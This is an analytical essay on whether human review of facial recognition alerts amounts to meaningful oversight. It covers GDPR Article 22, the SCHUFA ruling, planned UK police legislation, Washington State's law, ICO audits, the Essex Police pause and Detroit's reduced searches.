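The GDPR already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. Those who rely on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on biometric data, which need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. (The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.)

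An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who has no influence over the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and routinely approving the machine's output does not count as oversight.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could not have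 got an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to tell the applicant.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The Act relaxed the restrictions for most kinds of data, but kept strict conditions for important decisions that rely on biometric data. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

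### A guard who always follows the alert

Suppose a supermarket buys alerts from a face recognition company. When an alert arrives, the guard tells the customer to leave. He has received 100 alerts this year and followed all of them.

The guard's record of following all 100 alerts doesn't by itself show whether he is meaningfully involved. If his alerts were as reliable as London's, where ten in 2,077 were false, there would be a 62 per cent chance that all 100 were correct, in which case a careful guard would have followed them too. If one alert in ten were usually false, that chance would be about one in 38,000, and he would almost certainly have thrown out innocent people. The override rate, the share of results that reviewers reject, means little unless compared with the share that are wrong.

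A court would need to know what the guard does when an alert arrives. If he compares the faces, asks for identification when he is unsure and could let the customer stay without getting into trouble, he is probably making the decision, even though he has never disagreed with an alert. If the alert shows only a name and a location, or his manager disciplines guards who ignore alerts, the decision is automated in substance.

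In that case, the SCHUFA ruling might also make the company that sends the alerts responsible, since the shop draws strongly on them. The company could answer that its staff check each match first. If they really do, the decision may not be solely automated. The company could also argue that losing access to one supermarket matters less than losing a loan, but that argument is weaker if it sends the same alert to every shop in town.

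If Article 22 does apply, the supermarket would need a law that permits the practice, because people on its watchlist are unlikely to have given explicit consent. The AI Act's two-person rule would be simpler to apply once it binds the supermarket. A guard who doesn't look at the faces hasn't verified anything, so at least two other people would have to do the verification.

### Britain's planned law

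On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a law on police face recognition and an independent body to enforce it. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police use will have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", and forces may use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Police technology will need independent testing for bias by age, sex or race. The government also promises a statutory code of practice for police and another for businesses, including shops.

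The effect of this condition will depend largely on how the law defines "could be in the area". With 15,000 names on a list, an officer can nearly always believe that one of them might walk past. The condition would restrict the police only if they needed a reason to expect particular people. The High Court found that London's present policy does not always require this.

The Home Office says that, in extreme cases, the new body could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a police force. That is a weaker power than the one Biometric Update described, which was to pause deployments. The Met ran about 17 deployments a month in the year to September 2025, so a force could use a faulty system many times before a judge heard the case.

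William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, urged the government during the consultation to prevent policing from being "reduced to the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", as The Stack reported. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan and its compliance powers but said it doesn't explain how necessity and proportionality will be measured in law, which safeguards will be in the Act itself and which only in the code, how the rules will be enforced on businesses, or whether the new body will have enough money.

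The UK data protection regulator warned that a new body could contradict existing ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*. The regulator thought more specific legislation could best prevent this.

The UK government plans to use live face recognition for general immigration enforcement, which could put people on a watchlist for overstaying a visa, a civil matter. The Home Office says the commissioner, Webster, is among those who oversee this use. But Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that Webster told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him on the policy and that such use is outside his remit. The new framework is meant to cover other public bodies as well as police, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*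 (2026) proposes to merge the existing oversight roles. That could close the gap in oversight if the law names immigration officers.

Big Brother Watch called the plan "totally inadequate" because codes of practice offer little legal accountability when someone breaches them. The group wants the government to stop expanding face recognition until the safeguards exist. The timing lends some support to this objection, as the government has already paid to triple the number of camera vans, but the bill meant to contain the safeguards had not reached Parliament by mid-November.

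Critics disagree about whether Britain should copy the EU's AI Act. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberty, favours a law inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises against it, calling the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The Act's exceptions for police searches and to the two-person rule support much of Statewatch's case, though its limits on live use are far tighter than anything in the British plan.

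### Evidence before use in Washington State

The American state of Washington relies more on what a public agency must do before it uses face recognition. A law in force since July 2021 requires the agency to notify its legislative authority, such as a city council, that it intends to use the technology. It must then publish a report on the system's purpose, data and error rates, and hold public meetings. If the results will inform important decisions, the agency must test the system in the conditions where it will be used. Live identification generally requires a warrant, except in emergencies. Police can't rely on a match alone as grounds for an arrest.

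Washington also requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions, which it defines as review by someone with the required training and the authority to alter the decision. This is clearer than the British phrase but easier to satisfy, since a trained guard with full authority who never looks at the picture would seem to meet the definition. The operational test is the more useful safeguard, although it covers only the software and not the people who check its results.

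### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. He argued that the policies can also do harm. They legitimise flawed systems by letting an agency answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it, and they leave that person to take the blame when something goes wrong.

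On the first point, the evidence from recognition systems is mixed. Untrained reviewers in the American test rejected many true face matches, but they were still useful because they caught most of even the hardest false ones. Green's claim fits voices much better, since most listeners in the courtroom experiment did too badly to be useful.

His second point has a close parallel in Britain. The Home Office cited human checks as the protection against bias in the national database's software, although the laboratory that measured the bias had not tested those checks. In the November announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, gives a similar assurance, referring to "a real police officer making the final decision".

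Defenders of oversight can reply that these faults come from weak rules, and that a law can require proper staffing, testing and proof. Green himself proposes some requirements of this kind. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public review before using the algorithm. Article 26 covers part of the staffing, and Washington's law part of the testing and public review. Neither expressly requires a deployer to prove that its reviewers catch errors.

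Such proof need not be expensive. If a police force planted 100 realistic false matches in its reviewers' normal work and they rejected 80, their true rejection rate for similar false matches would probably be between 71 and 87 per cent. The force could then estimate how many innocent people would still come under suspicion.

Deciding what follows would be harder if the reviewers did badly. Green would not let the agency rely on them to justify the system. A European regulator could in principle reach the same result, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". But the regulator would need figures on how often reviewers fail, and the Act doesn't clearly oblige anyone to collect them.

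## Records, audits and the power to suspend a system

To find out how often its reviewers fail, a deployer needs four facts about every alert: what the system showed, what the reviewer decided and how long that took, what staff then did, and who the person actually was. Software can record most of this automatically, but establishing the person's identity takes more work. Without it, nobody can tell whether reviewers are exercising control or merely approving the system's alerts.

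### Two teams with the same override rate

British police already keep many of these records. In their procedure for live face recognition, Essex Police (2026) require the operator to log every alert and the street officer to report back after every stop. The software also keeps a full record of its users' actions.

The log is least reliable for alerts that the operator dismisses on sight, which Essex Police's policy (2026) counts as false. If the operator wrongly dismisses a wanted man, the log will show a software error and a correct decision by the operator. Somebody could re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts, but they would have to do it fairly quickly, because Essex generally deletes the footage within 31 days.

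Decision times are useful mainly for comparison. An operator may need only a second to see that the software has confused a man with a woman. But if the average check falls from 20 seconds to three as alerts become more frequent, the operator has probably started to approve them without looking properly.

The override rate is easy to calculate from a log and easy to misread. Here are two imaginary teams that each reject 5 per cent of their alerts:

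| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alerts among them | 50 | 300 |
| Alerts rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Rejected alerts that were false | 48 | 48 |
| False alerts accepted | 2 | 252 |
| Share of false alerts caught | 96% | 16% |

A supervisor who re-examined only the rejected alerts would not see that Team A is excellent and Team B is negligent, because both teams were right about 48 of the 50. Team B's mistakes are among the alerts it accepted. Officers in the street usually discover such mistakes when they speak to the person, but a shop that sends a customer away may never discover them.

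### Tests with known answers

Police can measure how often a system recognises people on a watchlist by putting officers or staff on a test list, called a Blue Watchlist, and having them walk past the camera during a deployment. The share of passes that produce an alert is the true positive identification rate. The College of Policing notes that a force can measure this rate only in this way, because nobody knows how many other people on the watchlist walked by undetected.

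Testing the software on a handful of volunteers gives only a rough estimate of its recognition rate. If it recognises nine out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. Essex runs the test at the start of a deployment, so it may also miss problems that appear later, when the street gets crowded or the light fades.

Recorded footage can also reveal people the system missed. *Equality impact assessment*, the Essex force's review of fairness (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), describes how staff replayed a day's video after a false alert in Southend in October 2024. They used the same watchlist but lowered the threshold from 55 to 40. The software flagged the five people it had flagged on the day and four more, all of whom seemed to be on the list. The live setting had therefore probably missed about half of the listed people the software could have found.

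Neither test measures how well the reviewers catch errors. Measuring that requires slipping known false matches into their queue. For a database search, a force could submit a picture of a volunteer who isn't in the database, so every candidate is wrong. For a street camera, it could show the operator a recorded pair of faces that the software has confused before, and reveal the test before an officer stops anyone. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

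Planting false alerts also makes them more common. About one in 200 of the alerts London's operators see is false. If the Met planted 100 false alerts in a year, the share would rise to about one in 20, and operators who expect errors may look harder for them. This is a good reason to keep planting them permanently, because if the force stopped after a successful test, its operators might soon do worse than the test had suggested.

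### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has checked whether police forces have the records and rules that such tests depend on. In 2025 and 2026 it carried out five audits, one covering both South Wales and Gwent, and then audited the Met. The first five produced 107 recommendations, according to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*. Biometric Update reported in *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* that forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted 14.

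The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better training, fuller records of what data police use and where it comes from, proper control over how long they keep images, and regular checks for accuracy and bias. It also recommended comprehensive logging. Its ratings for five forces were:

| Force | Live use | Searches of stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Essex | Reasonable | High |
| Leicestershire | Not in use | Reasonable |
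| West Yorkshire | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Greater Manchester | Reasonable | Limited |
| Metropolitan Police | Reasonable | Reasonable |

The ICO found that compliance was generally better in live use, although Essex was an exception. Greater Manchester got its low rating because it had no policy for searching the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

The ICO gave the Met the same ratings for live facial recognition and for searches of stored images, but Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 11 recommendations for live use and 18 for searches. All three urgent recommendations concerned searches, as did another 11 of high priority. The force's data protection officer seemed detached from the oversight of searches. Staff said they searched the national database only after the Met's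 own system had found no match, but the force had not documented this properly. The ICO also couldn't confirm that investigators were meeting deadlines for deleting the images they had searched with. In live use, the Met did not give operators refresher training or officially record who had completed their training.

Searches probably fare worse than live deployments because of how police carry them out. Each live deployment has an application, a named authorising officer and a watchlist that staff delete within a day. Searches are small, frequent and spread among many investigators, and they use databases built up over decades. No single search seems important enough to need its own paperwork. Two major court cases over live cameras also forced police to write better rules for them. The police inspectorate found that most forces couldn't show they had audited even 1 per cent of their searches,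 which fits this explanation.

A "reasonable" rating is modest evidence of human control. The ICO audited forces with their consent, reviewed their policies and records, interviewed staff and watched demonstrations. It did not measure how many false matches reviewers caught. In principle, a force whose operators approve every match could get a good rating if its paperwork was in order.

### The Essex pause

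Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. A small trial on police officers had produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, but the force chose a more cautious 55. It then commissioned two outside studies, whose results seemed to conflict.

In early 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested Corsight's live facial recognition system by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. With the match threshold set at 55, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of the actors on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women, and Black people more often than white people by about ten percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system on its own 2022 footage from London and Cardiff, and found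 a recognition rate of 89 per cent and no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

The studies disagree less about bias than they appear to. The laboratory found that the software recognised 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of white men, a gap close to the one in Cambridge's results. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and two studies that find a gap in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone. The studies disagree more about how many listed people the system finds, and the Chelmsford test is probably the better guide to how it performs on Essex streets.

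This bias makes a wanted Black person more likely to be caught than a wanted white person, but it doesn't lead police to stop innocent people. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, thought it warranted further investigation. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, also report that four of the six people wrongly identified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Chance alone would produce four or more in about one in 27 such tests. Ashby and colleagues report no disparity in wrong identifications at a threshold of 55, perhaps because some of the six errors occurred only at lower thresholds.

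The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The force has given two explanations for stopping. Ashby and colleagues write that it paused after three false alerts in nine days. Essex Police, in a paper on the test results, say they paused after receiving the Cambridge study, while they waited for the laboratory's. Both may be true, since the Cambridge report seems to have arrived around then. The ICO's audit was not the cause, because it took place in November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had already stopped by then.

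Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from the ICO's audit document. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that it had warned the force about accuracy almost a year earlier, and that the warning was confirmed only after Essex had scanned a total of 2.5 million people's faces. The group's concern was reasonable, because Essex had earlier justified its approach with a threshold of 0.6 that came from tests of the Met's NEC software and could not be relied on for Corsight's.

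During the pause, the force and its supplier changed the settings so that the software rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide. It also waits until a passer-by's face reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. These changes should prevent errors like the one on 18 August, which involved a tiny image, but they might not have prevented the other two. On 23 August the picture was of reasonable quality, and the person officers stopped looked very similar to the person in it. On 26 August the picture was a large side view of a missing child, and the false match scored 75, so even a threshold of 65 would not have stopped it. Officers had stopped the wrong person in at least three of the force's four false alerts, so Essex needed more than better pictures.

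The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. Taylor warned that a higher setting would miss dangerous offenders, and that lowering it to 51 would find only slightly more people and cause more false alarms. Corsight says it has reduced the disparity in its algorithm. If Essex now uses the improved version, both studies describe an older one, and the force should test again.

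Essex also introduced quarterly reviews of alerts by age, sex and ethnicity. But it doesn't normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, arguing that police don't need the information. That is a fair privacy argument, but the reviews are hard to interpret without the data. If a third of alerts concern Black people, nobody can tell whether the software recognises them more readily or the watchlist contains more of them.

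Deployments resumed in April 2026. The later figures below come from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

| | August 2024 to August 2025 | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned (attempted matches) | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
| Alerts | About 350 | 173 |
| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
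| Interventions | Not given | 143 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |

Alerts per face scanned have more than tripled, which could reflect better sites, better watchlists or better software. The absence of false alerts is weaker evidence of improvement, because even at the old rate of four false alerts per 2.6 million faces, the force would have had a 58 per cent chance of seeing none among 353,000.

Thirty of the 173 alerts led to no intervention. Unless police confirmed those people's identities in some other way, the claim that none of the 30 was false depends on someone's judgement, in each case, that two pictures showed the same person. One entry in Essex Police's published log, apparently from after the restart, shows no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the wrong box.

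The same web page gives the total scanned before the pause as more than 108,000 faces, while the equality assessment gives almost 2.6 million. The four false alerts therefore amount to either one in 27,000 faces or one in 647,000. The larger total is far more plausible, since a single deployment in Southend scanned 39,401 faces, but a force that relies on its records to show that people are in control should have noticed the discrepancy.

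### Who could have stopped the cameras

Under the Essex policy, the silver commander, the officer who runs the operation, has "absolute discretion to suspend or terminate" a deployment on the day. Operators must report any concerns about the system to this officer, who must also review during the deployment whether it is still necessary and whether there are enough staff to handle alerts. A chief officer can veto a deployment before it starts.

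The rules are much less clear about suspending the whole programme. A silver commander can end one deployment, but this doesn't prevent another the next day. The force's Strategic Board is its senior body for face recognition, and the chief constable could presumably order a halt, but the public explanations identify the decision-maker only as "the force". Outside the force, the ICO can ban a use of personal data through an enforcement notice, while the planned national regulator would have to ask a court to impose a ban.

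The force's own limit on errors did not require it to stop either. Essex accepts up to one false alert per 1,000 faces, or 34 in an average deployment of 34,000 faces. It paused after three false alerts in nine days. That decision was creditable, but it depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge. A written trigger, such as two stops of the wrong person within a month, would make the next pause less dependent on that person. The rule should also specify who may end the pause and what evidence they need.

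### Nine searches in Detroit

Detroit has reduced its use of face recognition without suspending it. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. The settlement bans arrests based only on a search result and a line-up. It also requires police to have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. This addresses the risk that a witness will pick out an innocent person whom the software selected for looking like the culprit.

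Detroit police made 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement can't explain the whole fall, because it came at the end of June 2024, and at the previous year's pace police would already have made about 50 searches by then. A 2023 lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom officers had arrested when she was eight months pregnant, probably also made detectives more cautious.

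Victoria Camille, one of the city's police commissioners, welcomed the low number of searches because she thinks face recognition should be a last resort. Her view has some support, since the searches in 2025 mostly concerned murders, serious assaults and robberies, and nine searches are few enough for someone to review every one. But all nine were for Black men, so the question of who bears the risk of a mistake remains.

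Only one of the nine searches produced a lead. If the 91 searches that police no longer make each year had produced leads at the same rate, Detroit would be giving up about ten leads a year. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single success, and some of those leads would have pointed to the wrong person. The lost leads have to be weighed against three known wrongful arrests since 2019. Someone could reasonably accept losing the leads to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests, though victims of unsolved robberies might disagree.

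The settlement allows police to keep searching but restricts what they do with the results. If detectives stopped searching because they could no longer go straight from a match to a line-up, the control is working, since those were the most dangerous searches. If they stopped because they feared another lawsuit, they may be neglecting a useful tool in cases where they could have found independent evidence. Search counts alone can't distinguish between these reasons. To find out, the commissioners could sample violent crimes from 2025 in which a camera recorded an unidentified suspect's face, and ask the detectives who didn't run a search why they didn't.
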